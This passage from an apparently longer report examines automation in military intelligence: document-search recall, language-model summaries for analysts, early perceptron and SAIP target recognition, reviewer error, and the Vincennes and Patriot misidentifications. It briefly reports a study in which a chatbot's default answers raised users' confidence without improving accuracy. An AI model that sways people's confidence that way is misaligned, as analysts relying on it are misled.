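Another reason was the size of the collection. Some single words would have retrieved more than 10,000 documents, so the paralegals added further words to narrow the search. Suppose the chance that a searcher thinks of a useful word is 60%, and the chance that a relevant document contains it is 70%. The search then finds that document with a probability of 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. For a second word, let these chances be 50% and 60%. If the search requires both words, and all four chances are independent, the probability falls to:

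0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12.6%

With five words and a 70% chance at every step, it is less than 3%. Related words tend to occur in the same documents, so real searches probably lose less. But the paralegals often combined four or five words, and the calculation shows how quickly losses can grow with each added word.

The lawyers were good at recognising a relevant document when they saw one. When Blair and Maron secretly gave them some of the same documents again, their ratings were almost perfectly consistent. But they underestimated how many relevant documents they had not seen. Most of the documents the searches returned were relevant, so the lawyers had little reason to suspect that many were missing. When they ran five of the searches themselves, recall rose only from about 11% to 15%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

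None of these people were intelligence staff, and the comparison fits some kinds of intelligence better than others. Officers often write reports in standard formats with standard terms, which should make them easier to search than a company's letters and minutes. Intercepted conversations are presumably harder to search, because someone who suspects that an enemy is listening has a much stronger reason to avoid the obvious word than the people in the lawsuit, who avoided "accident" out of embarrassment.

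The software has also improved. In a critical reply, Salton (1986), a computer scientist who had earlier reported good results for full-text search, suggested that better weighting of search words might have helped, although he accepted that STAIRS was typical of the systems then in use. Current software can match by meaning as well as spelling, and would probably connect "accident" with "unfortunate situation", though it is less clear that it would connect "trap correction" with "air truck". Even a better search shows people only the documents it finds, so they may be just as wrong about what it has missed.

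### Memory and filing by hand

People lose material too. Blair and Maron cite experiments in which different indexers gave the same document different subject terms, and the same indexer chose different terms on another day. They did not test a hand-made index of the lawsuit documents, so their 20% doesn't show that one would have done better. No lawyer could remember 350,000 pages, although Fitts and his colleagues had credited people with storing a great deal and recalling the relevant part. The CIA author who made a hundred errors had relied too much on his own knowledge, and the Biographic Register would have helped him.

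This seems right but incomplete. Nobody could run a modern intelligence agency from memory, and a computer search that finds only 20% of the relevant documents may be far better than depending on a clerk's memory, which is lost when the clerk retires. But people who rely on records instead of memory may lose the ability to notice when the records are wrong.

The psychologist Evan Risko and colleagues tested this in 2019. They had volunteers save lists of words in a computer file, so they would not need to memorise them, and then secretly added a word to the file. Most volunteers did not notice. A list of unrelated words is a poor model of an intelligence file, because an analyst who knows the subject may spot an entry that makes no sense. It is a better model of a file on an unfamiliar place, where one entry looks as plausible as another.

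An entry can also become wrong without anyone tampering with it, as happened with the outdated target record at Minab, the Iranian town where a strike hit a school in February 2026. The person who wrote an entry may remember how old it is, but someone who finds it through a search will know only if the system displays the date and she looks at it.

### From search to summary

For a long time, analysts could search a telephone intercept for keywords only after a linguist had transcribed it. Speech-recognition software can now produce a rough transcript of every call, so analysts can search recordings that no person has heard, including large stores such as those behind Israel's Lavender and Gospel targeting systems. But the software may get names wrong, especially in dialect or on a bad line. A search for the correct name can then miss the call, just as a search for "gauge" in the lawsuit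 missed documents that said "guage".

Automatic summaries are an old idea. Borel described a trial in which the US Army and IBM had a computer produce abstracts of field reports. The program scored each word by how often and where it occurred in the report, scored each sentence by its words, and printed the highest-scoring sentences. The program could easily drop a rare detail that mattered, but it printed only sentences that the reporting officer had written.

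A language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to predict what words come next. In a typical system, a search program selects passages that seem relevant to the analyst's question, and the model writes an answer from them in new words. The analyst can miss something because the search did not select it, or because the model left it out or changed its meaning when rephrasing it. She can usually detect the model's errors by reading the selected passages, but that takes up much of the time the summary was meant to save.

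Suppose there are three reports about the farm with the missile launcher. A military attaché saw fresh tracks of heavy vehicles, a villager heard about a launcher from his cousin, and the cousin reported it himself. A model might summarise these as "multiple sources indicate launcher activity at the farm". That is defensible, but only two of the sources are independent, and only one of those claims to know of a launcher. An analyst reading the originals would probably notice that the villager was repeating what his cousin had told him.

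According to an Air Force Research Laboratory paper reported in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (March 2026), wide use of language models makes people's writing and thinking more alike, and favours dominant styles over other voices and ways of reasoning. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who helped write the paper, told Defense One that this "washes away signals about who the author is", which readers need to judge a text. He also argued that the models' step-by-step style of reasoning could discourage experienced analysts from following hunches, which he considers essential for spotting rare exceptions.

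The loss of the author's voice is the more convincing of the two points, although human editors cause it too. An agency's house style exists partly to make reports sound alike, and a person who writes an abstract also leaves out hesitations. But many human editors will make different omissions, while one model used across a whole command may make the same omission for everybody. The claim about hunches is harder to assess, because a gut feeling can reflect long experience or prejudice. An analyst who has to set out her reasoning may well discover which it is.

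Defense One describes two other studies from early 2026. Researchers at Wharton found that people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's default way of answering affected people much as confirming evidence would, in that they became more confident but got no closer to the truth. For an analyst who already suspects a launcher at the farm, such answers could be worse than a search that returns too little.

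Dehghani's remarks about analysts are inferred from research on language models in general, and the article does not describe any of this work as a test of intelligence analysts. Unlike ordinary users, analysts are trained to weigh sources, but they also work under time pressure that most experiments do not reproduce. The CIA's trial of Intellofax used intelligence staff, but it tested whether the system could find documents, not what the analysts concluded from them.

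Armed forces are adopting these tools anyway. The Maven Smart System already contains a language model, and ExecutiveGov (2026) reported in June that OpenAI planned to add ChatGPT in July to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for such software. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how such tools affect their users. A former senior military official suggested that it might have skipped this because it was in a hurry to deploy them.

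Blair and Maron's method could measure part of the problem. Someone could take a random sample of the reports that a summary left out, mix them with some that it used, and ask analysts which ones they would have wanted to see. This would be expensive, since Blair and Maron's study of 51 requests took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. Measuring speed, as the NSA did with Harvest, is much easier. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division had its own online document search system. *Optimization of Retrieval Techniques and File Structures for the CIRCOL*, a February 1974 study that the website The Black Vault has published, examined how twelve factors affected the time that system's users waited for an answer.

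## Photo-interpretation before deep learning: the perceptron trials and semi-automated image analysis

A computer can find the word "launcher" in a report by comparing letters. Finding a launcher in an aerial photograph is harder because its appearance changes with the viewing angle, the time of day and snow cover, and for decades people searched nearly all photographs by eye.

A photo-interpreter examined film on a lit table through a magnifier. When she noticed something, she compared it with earlier photographs of the same place to see what had changed. She recognised objects by shape, shadow and setting. From directly above, a water tower and a fuel tank may both look like circles, but the tower casts a longer shadow and the tank probably stands near a road or a pipeline.

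She also measured objects in the photographs. To find an object's length on the ground, she multiplied its length on the film by the aircraft's altitude and divided by the camera's focal length. From a U-2 spy plane at 70,000 feet, a camera with a three-foot focal length reduced everything by a factor of about 23,000, so a 67-foot missile was less than a millimetre long on the film. To find an object's height, she multiplied the length of its shadow by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. When President Kennedy asked in October 1962 how the CIA knew that the objects photographed in Cuba were medium-range missiles, Arthur Lundahl, who ran the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), said they knew from the length.

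### The perceptron

Lundahl's interpreters could keep up with the photographs only by working late. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022) quotes his estimate that they worked 200,000 hours of overtime in the building they left at the end of 1962. In August 1960, the first successful CORONA spy satellite photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the previous U-2 flights combined, though much less sharply. Within two months, Lundahl proposed research on machines that could distinguish man-made features from natural ones and find particular shapes.

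In June 1963 his head of research, John Cain, reported that the centre had reached a plateau. Highly trained people were spending their time on a first look at "negatively significant or highly redundant" images, which O'Connor takes to mean images in which nothing had changed and repeated images of one place. During the Cuban crisis American aircraft had flown 168 low-level missions over known sites in under 25 days. The US Army wanted something similar to what the centre was seeking. In *Semi-Automatic Imagery Screening Research Study and Experimental Investigation*, Harley and Bryan (1963) called it screening, a rough early selection of the areas worth a person's attention.

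If a machine took over the job of seeing that nothing has changed, nobody would check the images it set aside, as with the launcher detector. The job still looks ideal to automate because it is easy for a person.

One candidate for the job was the perceptron, a trainable classifier that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. Its first hardware version, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid. Wires connected them more or less at random to a second layer of units, each of which switched on if enough of its sensors were lit. Each second-layer unit had an adjustable weight, and the machine added up the weights of the units that were on. It then assigned the object to one of two classes, depending on whether the total was positive or negative.

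The CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963) includes a paper model, with ten second-layer units, that learns to distinguish the letter P from the letter E. Ps should score above zero and Es below. All weights start at zero, and the model adds a fixed 10 to every total, so the first P correctly scores 10, but so does the first E. To correct an error, the training rule shifts the total about as far to the other side of zero, which here means subtracting 20. It takes 7, after rounding, from the weight of each of the three active units, and the E now scores 10 − 21 = −11. But two of those units are also active for the next P, which scores 10 − 14 = −4. The rule adds 1 to the weight of each of the seven units active for that P, raising its score to 3. Training continues, with one correction often spoiling an earlier one, until the model gets all eight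 examples right.

Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, described tests of the Mark I on shapes of military interest. The machine could not use real photographs, because 400 black or white points reduced them to a jumble of spots, so Murray's team traced objects from aerial photographs and filled in the outlines. After training on a ship, the machine recognised the silhouette in all 12 trials on a plain background and in 20 of 24 trials against a pattern imitating sea glare. It also reported a ship in 3 of 24 trials with the pattern alone. In another test it detected an aircraft inside a revetment (a protective bank of earth) in 11 of 12 trials, and gave 2 false alarms in 36 trials with empty revetments, aircraft in the open or other airfield structures.

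These are respectable results for 1961, but the ship and the aircraft were always the same way up. With letters, the machine found every X but also responded to 53 of the 90 other letters. In one series of tests with an X as the target, showing the machine a shape in four positions before it responded cut the false-alarm rate from 27% to 3%.

Cornell's engineers then designed a system for real photographs that did most of the processing before the perceptron stage. A program drew a square frame around each point and calculated the average brightness along the frame and its standard deviation, which measures how much the brightness varied. If the point's brightness differed from the average by more than two standard deviations, the program marked it as part of an object. Other programs separated the marked objects, turned them upright and enlarged them to a standard size. In one trial this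 made a few stray specks look convincingly like a building, and the engineers noted that the system would have to record how much it had enlarged each shape.

The CIA's file also reports a test on four types of aircraft, ships, buildings and tanks. The system classified 444 of 450 of these objects correctly, and mistook 8 of 270 other shapes for one of them. All the shapes were artificial silhouettes of the kind the earlier programs were supposed to produce, so the test left out detection, which the engineers considered by far the hardest part. The test also contained more objects of interest than other shapes. If only one shape in a thousand on real film had been of interest, about 3% of the alerts would have been correct at the same error rates.

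Cain's staff attended briefings on the perceptron in March 1963, when the Navy was about to stop paying for it. They thought the research was thorough and likely to be valuable, but slow to produce anything usable. In June Cain identified the main obstacle: someone or something first had to standardise the size and orientation of each object. NPIC supported the work for a while, but its next contract for automatic target recognition, in January 1966, did not include the perceptron. The justification for that contract listed several rival systems and serious deficiencies in each.

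O'Connor attributes the perceptron's decline more to slow computers, limited storage and a lack of training images than to the 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert that people often blame. Minsky and Papert proved that a single trainable layer cannot learn certain distinctions, but NPIC had moved on from the perceptron three years before their book came out. Rosenblatt had a handful of images, while the neural networks that later labelled drone video learned from enormous numbers of them.

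### SAIP

In the 1990s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried again with Semi-Automated IMINT Processing, or SAIP (IMINT is short for image intelligence). It used synthetic-aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a detailed image and works at night and through cloud. The Global Hawk drone was expected to cover 140,000 square kilometres a day with such a radar, an area somewhat larger than North Korea. SAIP's designers kept people involved for reasons similar to Fitts's. Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues (1998) wrote in *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation* that analysts could put imagery in context, which algorithms did poorly, but could not examine the huge amounts that algorithms could for long.

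Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, described and tested the system's main stages at Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts. The detector picked out points much brighter than their surroundings. It measured brightness against the local average and standard deviation, as Cornell's program had, but with a threshold of 3.5 instead of 2. The system then cut out a small image, called a chip, around each bright object.

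A discriminator then measured features of each chip, such as the object's diameter and how its brightness was distributed, and discarded chips whose objects looked more like trees or rocks than vehicles. The full system also checked the terrain and compared objects with those from earlier passes, so it automated some of the interpreter's remembering as well as her searching.

The classifier compared each surviving chip with 72 templates for each of ten vehicle types, one for every five degrees of a full circle. For each template, it subtracted the brightness of every pixel from that of the matching pixel in the chip, squared the differences and averaged them. It then labelled the chip with the vehicle type of the template that had the smallest average, or "unknown" if even that match was poor.

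To save time, the classifier used a rough comparison to pick the five most likely types, then ran a sharper comparison on only those five. The rough comparison ranked the right type first only 48% of the time but placed it in the top five 95% of the time. This two-step method made the classifier about 30 times faster and reduced its accuracy from 73.4% to 70%.

Novak and colleagues tested a simplified version of the chain, which left out the terrain and earlier-pass checks, on 1,528 images of military vehicles and 30 square kilometres of countryside without any. The last column below applies their rates to the 138 square kilometres that the Global Hawk's radar would cover in a minute.

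| After this stage | Vehicles still in the system | False alarms per km² | False alarms per minute of flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 95% | 30 | about 4,100 |
| Discriminator | 90% | about 1 | about 140 |
| Classifier | 80% | about 0.1 | about 14 |

That cuts false alarms 300-fold but loses about one in six of the vehicles the detector had found. The final rate is based on only three false alarms, so the true rate could easily be a fifth of that or three times as high. The number of false alarms also depends on the countryside. On a larger set of images, Sisterson and colleagues found that the detector left an average of 170 false alarms per square kilometre, nearly six times as many, and the number varied widely from place to place.

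The classifier also had trouble with vehicles that differed from its training set. The developers had built the templates from ten vehicles and tested them on eight others, including two more T-72 tanks. In sharp images (0.3-metre resolution), the classifier recognised a T-72 without side skirts 98% of the time, but one with fuel drums on the back only 85%. When it failed to recognise either tank, it nearly always labelled the tank "unknown", which is a fairly safe mistake because an analyst can then check the image herself.

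The classifier did much worse with the Humvee, a light four-wheeled vehicle that was not in its library. At the one-metre resolution meant for searching large areas, Novak and colleagues found that it correctly labelled only 84 of 194 Humvee images as "unknown". It labelled 71 of the others as the M113, a tracked armoured personnel carrier. O'Connor remarks that algorithms identify only what is already known, and here the classifier often matched an unfamiliar vehicle to a known one. Irwin (2024), in *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects*, argues that military institutions decide what a target means before anyone recognises one. Someone had certainly chosen the ten vehicles in SAIP's library beforehand. According to *An efficient multi-target SAR ATR algorithm* (1998), an enhanced version had to recognise 20, which would leave fewer vehicles outside the library but presumably add more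 templates that each of them could match by mistake.

SAIP gave the analyst the image chip, its label, a confidence value and the best-matching templates, so she could compare the images herself. She could also ask for a sharper radar image. Novak and colleagues wrote that seven analysts and a supervisor normally took about 30 minutes to produce a target report, and that with SAIP two analysts and a supervisor could do it within five minutes, which would cut the work from 240 person-minutes to 15. Sisterson and colleagues put the delay in existing systems at 5 to 15 minutes, so the comparison may overstate the time saved.

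It is also a claim about speed and staffing. Novak and colleagues published hit and false-alarm rates for the algorithms alone, which don't show whether three people with SAIP found as many launchers as eight without it. Such gaps were common. A few years earlier, Kolodzy (1993) had complained in *Multidimensional Automatic Target Recognition System Evaluation* that testing and military acceptance of such systems remained elusive.

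### What a reviewer misses

If there were one launcher in every 1,000 square kilometres, an analyst would get about 100 false alerts for each launcher at SAIP's final false-alarm rate, and fewer than 1% of the alerts would be real.

People are bad at finding things that are this rare. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. When tools were rare, they also gave up sooner on pictures without one. Psychologists call the increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. It resembles the stricter threshold for reporting a signal that people adopt on a long watch, but the volunteers could have looked for longer, because a picture doesn't fade like a radar blip.

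Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were accidental key presses. Volunteers who answer "no" hundreds of times in a row start pressing the key too early, and when Fleck and Mitroff let them correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. In later experiments with harder images, such as X-rays of luggage, the effect persisted even when volunteers could make corrections.

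The effect also occurs in professionals. Karla Evans and colleagues inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a screening clinic, where well under 1% of cases are cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 mammograms on their own, so that half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. Slips of the finger are unlikely to explain the difference, because radiologists spend much longer on a case than a volunteer does on a key press.

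If SAIP's software kept 80% of launchers and its reviewer missed 30% of those, the two together would find 56%. If the reviewer missed only 7%, they would find 74%. These numbers are borrowed, since nobody tested SAIP's analysts this way, but they show how much can depend on the reviewer. The filtering itself helps the reviewer by making launchers less rare among the images she sees. Airport security services go further and insert artificial images of weapons into the stream of real luggage, which also lets them measure what their screeners miss.

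Alerts can also distract people from targets that aren't flagged. Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens (2001) had 16 military personnel fly a simulated unmanned aircraft and search the terrain for camouflaged targets. For some targets, a cue on the display showed where to look, and it was correct either 100% or 75% of the time. The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected targets elsewhere in the scene, even though these had a higher priority.

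A study of mammograms by Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues (2004) suggests how large this harm can be. Twenty readers examined 60 cases with prompts from a computer, and 19 others examined the same cases without them. When the computer had not marked a cancer at all, readers with prompts recognised it 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without them. The researchers deliberately chose many cases on which the computer failed, and the two groups were different people, so the gap may well be smaller in an ordinary clinic.

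Unlike the launcher analyst, who sees only her alerts, SAIP's analysts had the whole scene with the alerts marked on it, and could in principle have caught what the software missed. But at one pixel per square metre, a scene of 138 square kilometres would fill more than a hundred computer screens of the time, and the analysts had about two minutes per scene, or about a second per screen.

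## Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003: two opposite errors in identifying aircraft

The crew of an air-defence system may have even less time than SAIP's analysts, sometimes under a minute, to decide whether to fire at an aircraft they cannot see. Two American systems, Aegis on warships and Patriot on land, track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptor missiles towards them. Neither is an intelligence system, but this report includes them because official inquiries into their accidents recorded in unusual detail what the machines did and what people paid attention to.

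The two accidents are usually presented as opposites, which is broadly right. In 1988 an Aegis crew had correct data on their screens but believed something else, while in 2003 Patriot crews accepted a computer's mistakes about friendly aircraft. The 1988 case is less clear-cut than this summary, however.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's memories. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The missiles hit the airliner about seven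 minutes after takeoff. Captain William Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

Aegis measured the aircraft's position, speed and altitude very accurately but could not identify its type, so people had to do that. The radar operators couldn't even judge the aircraft's size, and one of them first labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy".

Part of their evidence came from IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that signals an aircraft and reads the code it sends back. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner answered in Mode III throughout its flight, and the Aegis computers recorded no other mode for it. About three minutes after take-off, however, the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code on a separate read-out. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters used this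 code, so he announced a possible F-14.

The Mode II code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The read-out showed replies from one area at a time, and the operator had to move that area by hand. He left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, and atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. A Mode II reply from the aircraft itself would have been strong evidence of a fighter, but a reply from the airfield was about as likely whether a fighter or an airliner had just taken off, so it should have had little effect on the identification.

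Another member of the crew, the tactical information coordinator, questioned the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply. That reply could have prompted the crew to correct the F-14 label, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III too, and the label stayed.

The crew could also look the flight up, but a sailor had to check a schedule, whereas in the SAGE centres a computer had matched tracks with flight plans. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, the sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, Dubai was in a different time zone and the airliner had left 27 minutes late.

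Altitude was another clue, because an attacking fighter would be more likely to descend and a departing airliner should climb. The table compares the ship's data with what people on board said and did, with distances in nautical miles.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the ship's data | What people said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 40 miles | about 4,000 feet | A radio warning to the aircraft gives its altitude as 4,000 feet |
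| 34 miles | 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 |
| 29 miles | 7,000 feet | An officer tells the captain it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises his hand to acknowledge |
| 20 miles | about 10,000 feet | A radio warning gives its altitude as 10,000 feet |
| 15 to 12 miles | 11,000 to 12,370 feet | The information coordinator starts reporting that it is descending |
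| 10 miles | 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |

The sailors who radioed the warnings read out a higher altitude each time. Within about two minutes of the warning that gave the altitude as 10,000 feet, others in the same room were convinced that the aircraft was diving towards them.

The small read-outs at individual consoles showed the correct altitude. The large screens in front of Captain Rogers could not show altitude in real time, but they did show the label "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol. His air-warfare adviser had a small read-out in front of him and did not check it. The adviser told the investigators that data had meant nothing to him because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers was concentrating on the boats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear had thrown books and equipment onto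 the floor.

Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy, who suggested that the information coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure he is watching an attack may unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on USS Stark the year before.

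Recent experience supported the same conclusion. US ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft in the previous month, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But crews presumably challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so these figures are weak evidence of how common airliners were in the area. More than a thousand commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week.

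Scenario fulfilment is a plausible explanation, but nobody could test it afterwards. The investigators also considered a simpler one, that the coordinator read out the distance and his listeners took it for the altitude. This is easy to believe because the aircraft was at about 12,000 feet when it was 12 miles away, so "twelve, eleven, ten" would have sounded like a descent.

Some of the crew's memories were certainly wrong. One man remembered that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away. The investigators found that it reached that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell.

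Cox has a different explanation. Ships share radar tracks over a data link, and the airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131 during the flight. According to Cox, the computer reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. If so, when Rogers asked about 4474 and the crew told him that it was descending at 450 knots, they were correctly describing the Navy jet, not the airliner.

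The 1988 investigators concluded that no tracks had been mixed up over the data link, but their timeline partly supports Cox's version. It shows track 4474 about 110 miles away at 448 knots, close to the speed of about 445 knots that some of the crew remembered. The airliner never flew much faster than 385. However, the system dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the 448-knot reading, apparently before the coordinator began reporting a descent. Cox's version may therefore explain the speed the crew remembered better than the altitude the coordinator reported.

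### How much the errors mattered

General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified object approaching from a military airfield and ignoring warnings. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the Aegis data had been his only source.

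All three held positions in the organisation under investigation, and Crowe had himself given a mistaken account of the incident. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists his early claims that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. The ship's report that day also said the aircraft was descending. Cox adds that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters, a fact the Navy initially removed from the public version of the investigation. The ship's location matters because Rogers's decision to pursue the boats helped create the pressure on his crew.

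A second American ship, the frigate USS Sides, followed the airliner on a less capable radar. Her captain, David Carlson, judged that it was not a threat because it was climbing, was not heading for his ship and gave off no signals typical of an F-14. Cox reports that Carlson kept this to himself because he assumed the Vincennes had a better picture. Rogers's superior, who had no usable data link, approved the engagement partly because he trusted Aegis. Both men assumed that the Vincennes's crew had read the data from Aegis, which the crew had failed to do.

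Kahn and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on human judgement, use the case as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. That goes beyond the US Department of Defense investigation, in which Crowe said that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The system held data that pointed to an airliner, but it produced no conclusion for the crew to reject.

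There is also little sign that the crew distrusted machines. The air-warfare adviser did prefer colleagues to data, which is close to aversion. But the crew believed one display too readily while neglecting another. The F-14 label began when an operator took a reading from an electronic device at face value, which looks more like an error of commission.

### Patriot in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They were not supposed to shoot down aircraft, although they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. In March and April, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, and a US Navy F-18, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

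The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Its full report is classified, and the public summary lacks a second-by-second record like the one from the Vincennes. According to the summary, Patriot classified one of the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Because the batteries were there to shoot at missiles, classifying an aircraft as a missile nearly amounted to deciding to fire on it.

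In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery that he took for an enemy one. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriot had mistakenly tracked his fighter first, so the pilot also had to interpret a warning from a machine.

According to a 2024 study of automation bias by Kahn and colleagues, Patriot in automatic engagement mode selects a target and fires unless someone stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks threats, and a person has to start the engagement. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to respond. But in at least one of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved the attack on a misidentified track.

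The Defense Science Board found that operators had been "trained to trust the system's software". That would have made sense under a heavy missile attack, but in the actual war they engaged ballistic missiles nine times in a month, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Kahn and colleagues also cite criticism that the training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in using judgement.

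In a crowded sky, even a very accurate classifier can cause friendly aircraft to be shot down. If each of about 60 Patriot units had observed all of those flights, there would have been some 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and the two shootdowns would amount to less than one per million chances. Yet if the public count is complete, Patriot fired at nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so almost one in five of its targets was friendly. Nobody has published how many other wrong labels the crews noticed in time.

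It is less clear what a sceptical Patriot crew could have checked. On the Vincennes, the air-warfare adviser had only to look at the read-out in front of him. In 2003 the military IFF system performed very badly, as it had in many earlier exercises, so the absence of a friendly reply proved little. Communications were also poor, and the board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone". A crew that doubted the label, perhaps because a track moved more like an aircraft than a missile, might still have had no quick way to confirm the doubt.

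Automation bias explains only part of what happened. The crews probably gave the labels too much weight because they had learned to trust them, but other equipment that should have exposed the errors also failed. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) describes the causes as "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He mainly criticises the Army for automating the operators' work without thinking enough about the job that remained, and then training people as if supervising the system were easier than running it by hand. Bainbridge had warned of the same mistake in industrial plants.

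The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support them. This may save aircraft, but a crew that hesitates over every label may also let a missile through. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine of the missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them caused damage or deaths. In 1991 a Patriot battery had failed to engage an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia.

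### The Army, the Navy and other explanations

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| What the computer got right | Altitude, speed and civilian IFF code | Detection and tracking of the aircraft |
| What went wrong | An operator linked a military code to the wrong aircraft, and others reported a descent | The software classified aircraft as missiles |
| What the crew could check | Altitude on nearby read-outs, and the IFF code | Little, because IFF and communications were poor |
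| What else needed attention | A gun battle with small boats | Possible missile attacks |
| Deaths | 290 passengers and crew | Two British and one American aircrew |

Kahn and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two services organised people around similar machines. Aegis and Patriot have comparable modes, from manual identification to automatic firing. But the Navy gave several sailors a part in identifying each track and taught them that the equipment could fail, while the Army encouraged crews to rely on the automatic modes. In their account, the Navy was biased towards human decisions and the Army towards the machine's, and each service's accident reflected its bias.

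Army and Navy practices do seem to differ, and the board's finding about Patriot training supports the Army half of the explanation. The Navy half is weaker because the quotations about training come from a 1991 manual, published three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, and cannot show what that crew had learned. Under the manual, sailors who are short of time and cannot get the right IFF response must assume the aircraft is an enemy. This rule reflects scepticism about the equipment, but it would not have protected an airliner.

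Another difficulty is that the two services had different missions. An army that expects ballistic missiles has good reason to automate, whatever its attitude to machines. A ship in the Persian Gulf has to tell fighters from airliners, though both may use the same airfield and air routes. The accidents could have differed for this reason even if both services had trained people identically.

The theory also has very few accidents to explain. If each service had been equally likely to suffer either kind of error, this pairing would have occurred by chance a quarter of the time. The second Patriot shootdown adds little evidence, because it happened in the same war with the same type of system. The case of the frigate Sides also fits the theory poorly. Its crew belonged to the same Navy and watched the same airliner, but its captain judged the airliner correctly. He was not fighting small boats,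 and the airliner was not flying towards his ship.

*Machine Failing* (2024) uses both cases to support another theory, that flaws in how armed forces buy systems and develop software contribute to accidents. Some official recommendations fit this theory well. Fogarty wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF read-out follow the selected aircraft automatically, and the Defense Science Board wanted changes to Patriot's software and displays. Either of Fogarty's changes could have helped a frightened crew without altering anyone's attitude to automation. But investigators can find design flaws in almost any complicated system after an accident, so this theory is also hard to test on a few cases.

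The obvious lessons from the two cases contradict each other. A rule to trust the machine might have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the Tornado or the F-18. A rule that a person must make the decision would have changed nothing on the Vincennes, where people made every important decision, or in a Patriot battery whose operator had already approved the attack.

A fairer test of the organisational explanation would include crews' correct decisions. A Patriot operator who recognises a false missile and holds fire, or an Aegis crew who check the altitude and let an airliner pass, gives as much evidence about training as a crew who shoot, but such decisions rarely lead to a public inquiry.

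## Project Maven: computer vision for drone video, and the platform that grew from it

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries had minutes to judge an aircraft from a symbol on a screen. The people who watched drone video over Iraq and Afghanistan could see the vehicle or person they were judging, and often had hours to do it, but they struggled with the amount of video. A drone can circle over one valley for most of a day, and somebody has to watch all the footage to catch the few seconds that matter.

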